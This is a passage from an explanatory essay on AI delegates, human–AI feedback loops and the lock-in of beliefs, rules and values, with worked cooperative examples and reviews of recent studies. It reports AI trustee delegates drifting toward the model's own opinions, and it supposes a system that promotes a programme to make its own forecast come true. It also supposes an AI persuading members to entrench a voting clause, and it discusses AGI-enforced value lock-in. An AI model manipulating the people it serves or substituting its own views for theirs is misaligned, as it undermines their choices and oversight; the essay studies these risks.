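A digital twin is a model that uses data about one person to predict that person's answers. People don't answer the same questions identically two weeks apart, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). A score of 100% means the twin predicts someone's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports scores of 86% for twins built from interviews and surveys, and about 88% for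 twins built from more than 500 answers per person.

These scores look better than they are. On another set of questions, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins given a person's full data had an accuracy of 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629. The twins closed only about a third of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction. They did not significantly outperform models given only people's demographic details, so much of their accuracy may come from stereotypes.

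An average also doesn't show which option the errors favor, and this can decide a vote. Suppose the cooperative's 40 B supporters all have accurate delegates, but 12 of the 60 A supporters have delegates that vote for B. The delegates are right about 88 of the 100 members, yet B wins by 52 to 48. If the 12 errors had been split between the two sides in proportion to their size, A would have won by about 58 to 42.

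The model's own opinion is one likely source of lopsided errors. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had models vote on behalf of 100 invented American voters. The model either predicted how the voter would vote or acted as a trustee, estimating how each option would affect the voter over time and voting for the better one. When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, its votes on contested issues moved towards the position the model took with no voter to represent. Agreement with that position rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

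Trustee votes also moved closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree, such as restricting carbon emissions. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit, but every model's own position already matched the experts' on those questions. It is therefore unclear whether the models had worked out what was good for each voter or had fallen back on their own view. Some answers to the problem of changing preferences would require a delegate to serve a member's future self, which gives the model's own view more room to influence the vote.

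In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study real users of Habermolt, a public website they built. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and then joins discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement and ranks the proposals. The site uses the Schulze method, a Condorcet method, to combine the rankings. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (an average similarity of 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649, from only 33 opinions). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar.

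The site's winning statements scored higher for representativeness than those from nine other methods. However, the judges were language models that compared the statements with the agents' profiles and opinions, so a statement could score well by matching the opinion of an agent that had misrepresented its user.

Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction doesn't show whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed their mind, and it leaves the agent's earlier contributions to similar discussions as they were. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which happened. That would let designers separate the agent's mistakes from preference drift, since the two need different fixes.

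Delegates can also hand difficult questions back. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions only when its confidence was above 75%, and passed the remaining 49% of questions to the person. Its answers were off by an average of about one point on a seven-point scale. Twins can supplement polls, too. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), predictions from a language model improved estimates of collective preferences when the poll covered less than 30% of the people. People who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on, according to the same thesis. They would then be less able to notice when a twin was wrong.

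### Several systems and one population

Members of the cooperative may also use news feeds, shopping assistants and chatbots that affect what they want. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) models this kind of situation. Predictions are performative when they change what they predict, and with several systems, the data each one learns from depends on what all of them do. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps, whose recommendations together determine how long everyone's journey takes.

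This makes the no-action baseline ambiguous. If one system does nothing, the others carry on, so its baseline already contains their influence. Suppose the cooperative's system and an outside chatbot both make A more attractive:

| Systems in operation | Supporters of A if their effects reinforce each other | Supporters of A if both persuade the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperative's system only | 66 | 70 |
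| Chatbot only | 64 | 70 |
| Both | 80 | 70 |

In the reinforcing case, switching off the cooperative's system would reduce support from 80 to 64, so its influence is 16 members. The chatbot's influence, measured the same way, is 14. These influences add up to 30, although the two systems together gained only 20 supporters. In the overlapping case, switching off either system alone would change nothing, so each has an influence of zero even though together they converted ten people. Each operator could run an honest test and conclude that its system was harmless. Separate influence budgets would not detect this problem, because neither system would have used any of its budget.

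A shared baseline with both systems off gives the correct total in each case, but it doesn't determine how to divide responsibility between them. One way is to average each system's effect when it starts first and when it starts second. In the reinforcing case, this assigns 11 supporters to the cooperative's system and 9 to the chatbot. The calculation needs an estimate for every combination of systems. Ten systems have 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody can observe. People who avoid one system but still use the others can't substitute for a baseline with every system off.

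The estimates may also go out of date quickly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that competing systems can become unstable, with small changes in their behaviour producing large changes in the data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a stable alternative, an equilibrium in which each system's model is the best one for the data that the systems jointly produce. Every operator would then see its model fit the population as well as it could, even if the systems had largely created the population's preferences.

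## Lock-in through feedback between people and models

In a feedback loop, a system learns from people whose views it has already shaped, and then influences them again. Reward lock-in can hold one person's preferences in place. A loop between a system and all its users could do the same to a whole population, even if nobody intends it.

### One measurement counted twice

Suppose the cooperative's members want to know how many minutes a week programme A saves the average member. Ann times herself and gets 30 minutes. She tells the system, which has no other information, so it also answers 30. When Ann asks it, she mistakes its answer for a second opinion and becomes twice as sure. She then reports her firmer view, and the system becomes more confident too, although there is still only one measurement.

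In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train chatbots on human feedback as if the models had not influenced it, while users treat the chatbot as an independent third party. They hypothesize that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

### Private evidence and mutual trust

In the model, every participant, including the system, measures the same unknown quantity once a round, with independent random errors. A participant's private estimate is the average of their own measurements, and their private confidence is the precision of that estimate (one divided by its variance). If each measurement adds 1 unit of precision, private confidence after t rounds is t units.

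Each participant also has a combined belief, which adds what they hear from someone else:

new confidence = private confidence + trust × the other's confidence

The new estimate is the average of the two estimates, weighted by the two terms on the right. Suppose Ann estimates 30 minutes with 1 unit of confidence, the system estimates 20 minutes with 10 units, and Ann's trust in the system is 0.1. She counts the system's 10 units as 1, so she settles on 25 minutes with 2 units of confidence. Participants share only their combined beliefs, so Ann can't tell how much of the system's confidence came from her.

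A trust matrix records how much each participant trusts each of the others. With one system and three members, it looks like this:

| | in the system | in Ann | in Ben | in Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's trust | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Ann's trust | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's trust | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol's trust | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

λ1 is how strongly the system learns from each member, and λ2 is how much each member trusts the system. The zeros mean that members don't talk to one another.

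The N participants are the system and N − 1 members. If every member has 1 extra unit of confidence, the system gains (N − 1) × λ1 units from them. Each member then gains (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 units from the system. If this number is above 1, each member gains more confidence than the extra unit they started with.

Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's belief converges to the truth if (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 is at most 1, and that nobody's does if it is above 1. The printed theorem refers to the private estimates, which always approach the truth, but the proof concerns the combined beliefs. For other patterns of trust, lock-in occurs if the matrix's spectral radius exceeds 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each further round multiplies the echo in the long run. They also extended the result to trust that differs between members and changes slowly.

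### A small change in trust

The cooperative has 100 members and one system, so N = 101. If both trust values are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold, and beliefs still converge to the truth. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21 and beliefs never converge to the truth. The next table is calculated from the model's equations, starting with no evidence. Confidence is in units of one measurement.

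| Both trust values | (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 | Member's confidence after 100 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 524 | 1,098 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2,800 | 11,100 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | about 830,000 | about 11 billion |
| Every measurement counted once | – | 10,100 | 20,200 |

At 0.1, members are still less sure than the evidence warrants after 200 rounds, because they discount what they hear. But their confidence grows with the square of the number of rounds, and it exceeds what the evidence warrants after about 365. At 0.11, they are about 80 times too sure after 100 rounds.

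New measurements can't correct this, because each member receives one per round while the echo grows by 21% every two rounds. Early measurements have also passed through the feedback loop more times than later ones. At 0.11, the first 20 rounds determine about 85% of the final belief, however long the process continues.

In the theorem, a belief counts as "false" if it doesn't converge exactly to the truth, even if it ends up very close. The first 20 rounds include 2,000 independent measurements by members, so the final estimate would typically be off by only about 3% of the error in a single measurement. For the group to be badly wrong, members would have to share an error, for example because they all timed themselves in an unusually quiet month. The model rules this out by assuming independent errors, so it gives stronger grounds for concern about unjustified confidence than about large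 errors.

The lock-in also depends on trust staying high. If everyone lowers their trust from 0.11 to 0.09 after 100 rounds, the echo shrinks by 19% every two rounds, and after about 66 more rounds it carries less weight than the evidence. If trust stayed at 0.11, an outside study worth 10,000 measurements would help much less, moving a member with 830,000 units of confidence only about 1% of the way to the study's result.

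Having many users does not by itself push a system over the threshold. If the cooperative's system averages members' reports instead of adding up their confidence, λ1 is 1/100 and the product equals λ2. Lock-in would then occur only if members trusted the system more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a poll of millions may move someone less than a conversation with five friends.

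### Values have no true answer to miss

The theorem concerns noisy estimates of a fact, whereas a member's rating of programme A expresses a personal preference. Suppose 60 members would privately rate A at 10 and the other 40 at 0, and the system has no view of its own. If the same equations applied above the threshold, everyone's rating would end up near 6. The members would no longer disagree, but none of them would hold a false belief.

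Double counting would still mislead anyone who used the ratings to choose a programme, because 100 similar answers would look like 100 independent judgements. But the equations apply only if people treat others' preferences as evidence about their own. Someone might reasonably do this on a moral question, where others may have noticed a consideration they missed, but not about whether they enjoy an evening class.

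AI answers influence opinions as well as factual beliefs. In an experiment reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI on opinion questions rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after they read its response. This shows the AI's immediate influence on people, but a feedback loop would also require the AI to learn from their changed opinions.

### A simulation with 100 agents

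Qiu and colleagues simulated the whole loop with language models. They gave 100 agents, all run by GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The topics were whether public discourse had become stupider since 2016, whether population decline was good for the young, whether the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that formed its view from theirs, and then updated their opinions according to their assigned level of trust in it.

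Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions became less diverse and gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The pattern was the same across eight runs.

The averaging equations don't explain this shift to the extremes, since under them a balanced group would have stayed near the middle. The instructions may be part of the reason. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, that the agents themselves were keen to update, and that they must take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. The agents also received no new evidence that could have contradicted the authority. To separate the loop's effect from the model's own leanings, researchers would need to compare these agents with others that reconsidered their opinions without consulting anyone.

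Results with one model may not carry over to others. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) tested seven model variants on four topics. A shared feed ranked by the agents' votes made their wording more alike, but it did not suppress minority views across all the models.

### Diversity loss in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues used a loss of diversity as an early sign of lock-in, because researchers can't see whether a belief has become permanent. They studied WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a free site over about a year. They extracted the concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch.

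Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares random pairs of concepts from users' messages. For each pair, it finds the smallest branch that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

Suppose every pair of concepts in a tree of a million shares a branch of 1,000. The ratio inside the brackets is 1,000, so diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Diversity would be 1 if no two concepts were related and 0 if they were all identical. The main tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

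Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that users may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political concepts.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend in diversity suddenly turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. It did at all three switches with enough data, two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one for GPT-4, but other measures gave mixed results for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo switch. They then followed individuals among the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time, language and other factors. The estimated effect of updates on diversity was negative for all six measures, but it was statistically significant for only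 two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new model version can differ from the old one in abilities, style and refusals, any of which could change what people ask about. The feedback loop also requires new versions to learn from users' earlier opinions, and the analysis doesn't show that they did.

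Falling diversity is also an imperfect sign of lock-in. The measure is based on which concepts people mention, and two users who defend opposite sides of the same question may mention the same ones. A population could therefore become more divided without any change in the measure. Diversity of belief can also fall for good reasons, such as when people learn a fact and drop their wrong guesses.

### Later studies of users and loops

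No randomised trial of the complete loop appears to have been published yet. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the closest check on the WildChat evidence, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and compared them with users in a larger version of WildChat. Individual Copilot users changed their habits very little. The population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. A fall in diversity across a whole site could also come from turnover among its users.

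Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat overrepresents expert users and contains many automated requests. Qiu and colleagues had removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, but that doesn't make the remaining users typical. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 chatbot users and likewise found that the way people wrote to the chatbot settled early, although some patterns shifted with model updates. Neither their study nor Hicke and Tomlinson's measured moral or political beliefs, so users' values could still have changed while their writing habits stayed stable.

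Experiments have tested shorter loops. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Glickman and Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified people's initially small biases. The effect depends on the system, since Whalen's news report on the same work quotes Glickman as saying that accurate AI systems can improve people's judgements. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), a mixed network of people and AI agents reached agreement faster than a network of people alone, but the researchers ran each network only once.

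A population may also have several feedback loops. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained copies of the same model on simulated feedback from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. On survey questions that divide the parties and that the models hadn't seen in training, the paired copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of model. If people choose the model that already agrees with them, each audience could become more uniform while the population becomes more divided. Measuring diversity only across the whole population would miss the loss of diversity within each audience.

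In a smaller test, pooling feedback from both parties cut the disagreement between copies from 31.9% to 3.8%. But pooling also puts everyone into the same feedback loop, the situation that concerns Qiu and colleagues. The simulated audiences kept fixed preferences, so this experiment doesn't show whether real users' views would change.

### When the owner and the public take turns

A company usually chooses which outputs its next model learns from, and its users influence which outputs spread. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, ask what survives if both sides keep selecting. Each round of their loop has four steps:

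1. The owner, meaning the developer or platform, selects from the current model's outputs. The Bradley–Terry rule makes outputs with a higher reward for the owner more likely to win.
2. The next model trains on the owner's selection.
3. The public selects from the new model's outputs in the same way, for example by sharing or upvoting them.
4. The public's selection joins the data for later rounds.

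Both sides' preferences stay fixed. The paper describes three long-run results, depending on how far their favourite outputs overlap:

- **The same favourites:** only these survive, and variety disappears quickly.
- **Partly shared favourites:** only the shared ones survive, so each side loses the outputs that it alone liked best.
- **No shared favourites:** the owner's favourites survive, and the public decides only which of these remain.

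Falahati and colleagues report that experiments with simple simulated data and with GPT-2, an early language model, followed the same patterns. One text experiment is hard to interpret because the paper gives the owner's preferred sentence length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The public preferred five or six words, and the model settled at about four, so the owner prevailed only by the second description.

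### Does the owner prevail?

Two outputs, A and B, are enough to check the claim that the owner wins a conflict. A is worth 1 to the owner and 0 to the public, and B is the reverse. When the pool of outputs is large, a selection multiplies each output's share by e^reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The owner's selection therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e (about 2.72), and the public's selection divides them by e.

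If the model learns from both selections in turn, their effects cancel. The next table starts with 60% A and adds a third arrangement, in which a coin toss decides who selects each training example.

| Rounds | Model learns only from the owner | Model learns from both in turn | Coin toss for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% A | 60% A | 60% A |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 60% | 56% |
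| 3 | 97% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 60% | 53% |

The owner prevails only in the first arrangement, so the claim holds only if each new model reproduces the owner's selection alone. Falahati and colleagues assume this when they simplify the loop, although their fourth step adds the public's selection to the data. The assumption may be reasonable for a company that filters all its own training data and ignores upvotes, but not for one that trains on upvotes.

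The same assumption undermines the public's role in the other results. If the public's selection never reaches the model, it can't narrow down the owner's favourites or remove those that the public dislikes. If both selections reach the model, each output's share grows with the sum of its two rewards. Shared favourites then win, as the paper claims, but in a conflict the output with the highest total wins. A third output worth 0.6 to each side would total 1.2 and displace both A and B.

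The exact cancellation also requires large pools. If each side chooses between only two outputs at a time, A takes over completely from a 60% start and B takes over from a 40% start. The model's starting point determines the result, and neither side controls it.

### Three properties of a fair loop

Falahati and colleagues also present an impossibility theorem. It says that when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties:

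- **Full coverage:** outputs that only one side likes best keep a share in the long run.
- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the two sides' preferences would not change the result.
- **Independence of the starting point:** the result is the same whatever mix of outputs the first model produced.

In the example above, taking turns with large pools gives the first two properties: both outputs survive, and neither side has more influence. But the model keeps whatever share of A it starts with, whether 60% or 40%, so an accident in the first training set would be permanent.

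The coin toss gives all three. From any start that includes both outputs, the shares move towards 50–50, because selecting for A raises its share by less once A is common. So the theorem can't cover every loop that uses Bradley–Terry selection, although the paper states it that way.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), by the same researchers, analyses such random selection. It proves that, if outputs that please one side do little for the other, the model keeps producing both kinds, in shares close to how often each side selects. In the limiting case, the result maximises a weighted form of Nash welfare. A designer must still choose the weights. Equal weights count the owner and the public equally, even if the owner is a single company and the public is millions of people.

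### Fresh data when preferences move too

The Alignment Game keeps people's preferences fixed, so it leaves out how models change them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In its setup, users select outputs they like, the next model trains on the selection, and users' preferences then move towards what the new model produces. If the model trains only on these selections, an output with a large enough early lead comes to dominate, and users come to prefer it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in".

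They proved that mixing in enough reference data (real data from outside the loop) leads to the same long-run result from any starting point. An example with two outputs shows how the amount matters. Suppose the model and its users begin with the same lean, 60% of the reference data favours A, and users' preferences move halfway towards the model's mix of outputs each round. The example uses large pools and moderately sharp choices (τ = 1 in the paper's equations).

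| Share of reference data in training | Long-run share of A from a 60–40 start | From a 40–60 start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 7% |
| 50% | 74% | 74% |

With 10% reference data, the model keeps producing both outputs, but the starting point still determines which one dominates. With 50%, the starting point no longer matters, but the loop exaggerates the majority. An output with 60% support in the reference data makes up 74% of what the model produces. A company that checked only whether the model still produced both outputs would miss this distortion.

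Users who trusted the model less would move towards its outputs more slowly, but lower trust may not stop the model from influencing them. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI system argued against conspiracy theories. People who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among those with relatively low trust. Participants may have responded to the arguments themselves. If those arguments contain evidence that people can check, the model's influence can correct a false belief that a feedback loop has strengthened.

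Reference data helps only if it comes from people the system hasn't influenced, which rules out a new survey of members who have used the system for years. Data from before the system's release avoids this problem but gets older every year. The more heavily the system relied on this older data, the more slowly it would respond when members changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the system.

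## Lock-in through early rules and irreversible decisions

A feedback loop weakens when people stop trusting the system, but other early choices stay in force even after everyone has noticed that opinions have changed. For example, the cooperative may have sold the equipment it would need to switch programmes. Its rules may require two thirds of the members to vote for replacing the current programme, or an earlier majority may have made those rules almost impossible to amend.

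### Selling the equipment

Suppose 60 of the 100 members prefer programme A in January, and the cooperative will run A that month regardless. It can sell B's equipment now, which commits it to A for all ten months, or store the equipment for a month and decide in February. With probability p, the split reverses in February and stays reversed, with 40 members preferring A and 60 preferring B.

If the cooperative sells and nobody changes their mind, A satisfies 60 members a month, a total of 600. If the split reverses, A satisfies 60 members in January and 40 in each of the other nine months, a total of 420. The expected total is therefore

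600 − 180p

If the cooperative waits, it learns the split before it commits and can satisfy 60 members every month in either case. Suppose storage costs as much as satisfying 5 members for a month. Waiting then yields 595, which is better than selling if p is above 5/180, or about 3%. If p is 10%, for example, selling yields 582.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Here the option value is 180p, and storing the equipment costs the cooperative 5. The cooperative benefits only if it learns something and acts on it, so storing the equipment without repeating the survey would waste the money.

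The length of the commitment matters as much as the risk. Suppose the one lasting reversal has the same probability of occurring each month until it happens. Waiting another month then gains that probability × 20 members × the number of months left. At 5% a month, the gain is 9 in January and falls by 1 each month, so the cooperative should store the equipment until May, when the gain no longer exceeds the cost. At 0.5% a month, waiting in January gains 0.9 if the commitment lasts ten months, but 11.9 if it lasts ten years.

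These sums assume that the system can't affect p. Suppose p is 10% if the system leaves members alone, but the system can cut it to 1% by promoting A. Selling then yields 598.2, which beats waiting. A system that maximises the total would sell the equipment and promote A to make a reversal less likely. Its forecast that members would stay with A would also prove accurate. To prevent this, the managers could require the system to use the 10% chance of a reversal from the no-action baseline.

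### A default that everyone wants to change

Now suppose the cooperative has kept the equipment, but its rules keep the current programme, A, until 67 members vote to replace it. Members are split 60–40, so either side can block a change. In June a heatwave makes every member prefer B by 1 unit for that month. In July the weather will return to normal, and each side will prefer its usual programme by 3 units.

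If the A supporters accept B in June, B becomes the default, and the B supporters will refuse to switch back in July. Each A supporter would gain 1 unit in June and lose 3 in July, so they vote against B, although all 100 members would prefer it for June. If the members could adopt B for June only, with A returning automatically, everyone would gain 1 unit in June and A would still be in place in July.

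Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse this problem over an unlimited number of periods. Two players choose between policies L and R, their preferences shift from period to period, and the last policy stays unless both vote to replace it. In a given period, a player gets θ from R and −θ from L, where θ is negative if they prefer L. The player votes for R when θ is above a cut-off:

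cut-off = (discount factor / 2) × (value of inheriting L − value of inheriting R)

A player who would rather inherit R has a negative cut-off, so they vote for R even in periods when they mildly prefer L. The inherited policy matters only when the players disagree. Even if both players prefer R on average, the one who is less keen on it will defend L, because that player wants L whenever the two disagree.

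These defensive votes reinforce one another. If each side expects the other to block changes, the current policy will probably last longer, so controlling it matters more. In one example from the 2011 draft, with a discount factor of 0.95, the players' preferences conflict in 34% of periods. The draft reports that their votes conflict in 77%, although solving its equations fully gives about 86%. Patience increases the conflict, because patient players care more about the policy they will inherit. The published version shows that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

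Under simple majority rule, the median voter in this model has no reason to vote against their current preference, because they can always change the policy back. In the cooperative, the 60 A supporters would adopt B in June and restore A in July. The drawback is that the 40 B supporters get their programme only when the majority also wants it.

Rules that make one policy easier to adopt than to remove can backfire. Dziuda and Loeper give an example with three voters, in which two votes are enough to replace policy L with policy R, but switching back takes all three. The designers of such a rule presumably want R in place more often.

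| Rule | Share of time that L is in force |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 69% |
| Rule favouring R, if people vote by their current preferences | 55% |
| Rule favouring R, if people also consider what they will inherit | 99.96% |

The middle voter usually prefers L and knows that R would be very hard to remove, so they block R even in most periods when they want it. If a group made safeguards on its AI system easy to add but nearly impossible to remove, members who would have accepted a trial could resist them for the same reason.

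The model assumes that today's policy doesn't affect tomorrow's preferences. If people also come to prefer A after living under it for months, each side has another reason to control the default.

### Rules that decide how to change the rules

A group can vote to change its voting rule unless the rule prevents it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study which rules survive, and call a rule self-stable if a group using it would not vote to replace it.

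One of their examples has ten voters, who don't yet know what proposals they will face. Four are cautious and have a 1% chance of favouring any given change, while the other six are keen and have a 99% chance. Each wants the group's decisions to match their own wishes as often as possible.

If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all keen, so a keen voter has about a two-thirds chance of being one of them. If only three support it, the chance is slightly below half. Keen voters therefore want a threshold of four votes, and by similar reasoning, cautious voters want a threshold of eight.

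| Votes needed for any change | Who wants a different threshold | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten want a higher one | Yes |
| 4 | The four cautious voters want a higher one | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | The six keen voters want a lower one | Yes |
| 7 | The cautious want a higher one and the keen a lower one | No |
| 8 | The six keen voters want a lower one | No |
| 9 or 10 | All ten want a lower one | Yes |

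Only thresholds of seven and eight votes survive. A simple majority rule, which needs six votes here, does not survive because the six keen voters have just enough votes to make change even easier. A threshold of eight survives although most of the group would prefer a lower one, so a rule's survival is poor evidence that people approve of it.

Many groups therefore have a separate, stricter rule for amendments. Barberà and Jackson proved that majority rule for ordinary business is always self-stable if amending it requires unanimity, but a two-thirds requirement isn't always enough. In a group of 16, for example, 11 keen voters would form a two-thirds majority and lower the ordinary threshold below half.

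A rule has little protection if it is easier to amend than to satisfy. California used to require two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, which was less than either threshold required.

Strict amendment rules can also preserve the wishes of a short-lived majority. Suppose an AI system persuades seven B supporters to prefer A, which raises A's support from 60 to 67. Even if the persuasion lasts only until the vote, the 67 can pass a clause requiring 90 votes to replace A or to amend the clause itself. If 85 members later want B, they won't have enough votes to replace A.

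The self-stability model leaves out such influence. It also assumes that membership is fixed, that voters choose between two options at a time, and that voters who want change care as much about winning as those who don't.

### Could values last for thousands of years?

People who eventually lose patience with a clause can ignore it, replace its enforcers or found another cooperative. Some writers worry that advanced AI could remove these ways out for a whole civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The argument has four main premises:

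1. People build AGI and can give it the goal of enforcing a particular constitution.
2. The AGI keeps that goal and has enough power to enforce it.
3. The forces that ended earlier regimes become much weaker.
4. People in power choose to entrench their values.

For the second premise, MacAskill describes a dominant government whose police and military robots all obey the constitution. The government stores copies of the original AGI in several places. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check them, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant.

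The case for the third premise starts with death, which has allowed values to change because new generations have never inherited their parents' values exactly. Digital minds need not age, and their designers could choose the minds' preferences. A ruler wouldn't need to watch a population designed to be loyal. New technology has also upset old regimes, but MacAskill expects invention to slow as less remains to be discovered. Foreign rivals would matter less if one power ruled the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

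For the fourth premise, the Forethought essay cites the many rulers who have purged their opponents. A government also doesn't need to plan for eternity, because if it can secure ten years in power, it may use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a process lasts depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, starting at about ten years. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill's mechanisms give reasons to expect the risk to fall, but they don't show that it would fall this fast.

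Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature as locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. This definition is broader than one that requires a value to persist and be very hard to change, because it includes a society that keeps changing but is heading for a predictable outcome. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in how good the future will be, a measure of how widely the possibilities differ, will fall by about a third this century.

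The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values could be locked in permanently. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier arguments, he says this would require one power to take over and impose its will everywhere. He thinks only "foom", in which an AI improves itself so rapidly that it overtakes everyone else, could come close, and he considers it unlikely. He adds that even a ruler of Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. The later essay's point about defence partly answers his objection, since several powers could each entrench their own values if none could conquer the others. Competition from aliens might limit how long lock-in could last, but people could still live under a bad regime until then.

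The second premise also has a weakness that stored copies don't remove. Reloading the original is a good test for goal drift, much like giving June's data to a fresh copy of the cooperative's agent. But even a perfectly faithful original can give no clear answer to a case its makers never imagined. A constitution that protects "persons", for example, may not settle whether a copied digital mind is one person or two. The enforcers could extend the text, which could change the values, or they could refuse and apply old concepts to a world that no longer fits them.

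Existing AI agents offer only weak evidence either way. Some abandon their instructions under mild pressure while newer ones resist it, and tests lasting a few dozen rounds can't show what a far more capable system would do over centuries. The history of failed regimes is also weak evidence, because the argument is that the causes of their failure would disappear. The argument also requires all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance that all four were true. These figures are illustrative, but they show how plausible premises can lead to a conclusion that is uncertain but still likely enough to worry about.

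### Why a group may want some lock-in

The cooperative's fairest rules need some entrenchment to last. Under Nash welfare, the 60 A supporters get their programme in six months out of ten. If a simple majority can amend the rules, those 60 can return to majority vote and get all ten. Requiring 67 votes for an amendment protects the other side's four months. Constitutions entrench basic rights for a similar reason, since a right that any majority can remove gives little protection to people the majority dislikes.

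People also bind their future selves. Alice's instruction about unhealthy food would be useless if her assistant dropped it at her first craving. Groups may need the same assurance before they cooperate. Two nations that agree to share an AI system will want to know that the agreement will hold even after one becomes more powerful than the other. MacAskill suggests that treaties enforced by AGI could spare both sides a damaging conflict, although he doesn't think all of them would need to last forever.

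He also notes that if the risk of a later fascist takeover seems to justify entrenching liberal democracy, a fascist could use the risk of democracy to justify entrenching fascism. Confidence in one's own values is therefore a poor test of what to entrench, since everyone who wants to entrench something has it.

A more promising test is whether a protection lets later members change their minds. Rights to vote, criticise the system, see accurate records and leave all help people correct mistakes, while a clause guaranteeing programme A does not. The test doesn't separate all protections clearly, since the B supporters' four months are a guaranteed share of the results, and even a voting right protects today's idea of who should vote. Still, it explains why someone can consistently want to entrench a right to amend the rules but oppose entrenching any particular programme.

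### Who amends the values of AI models

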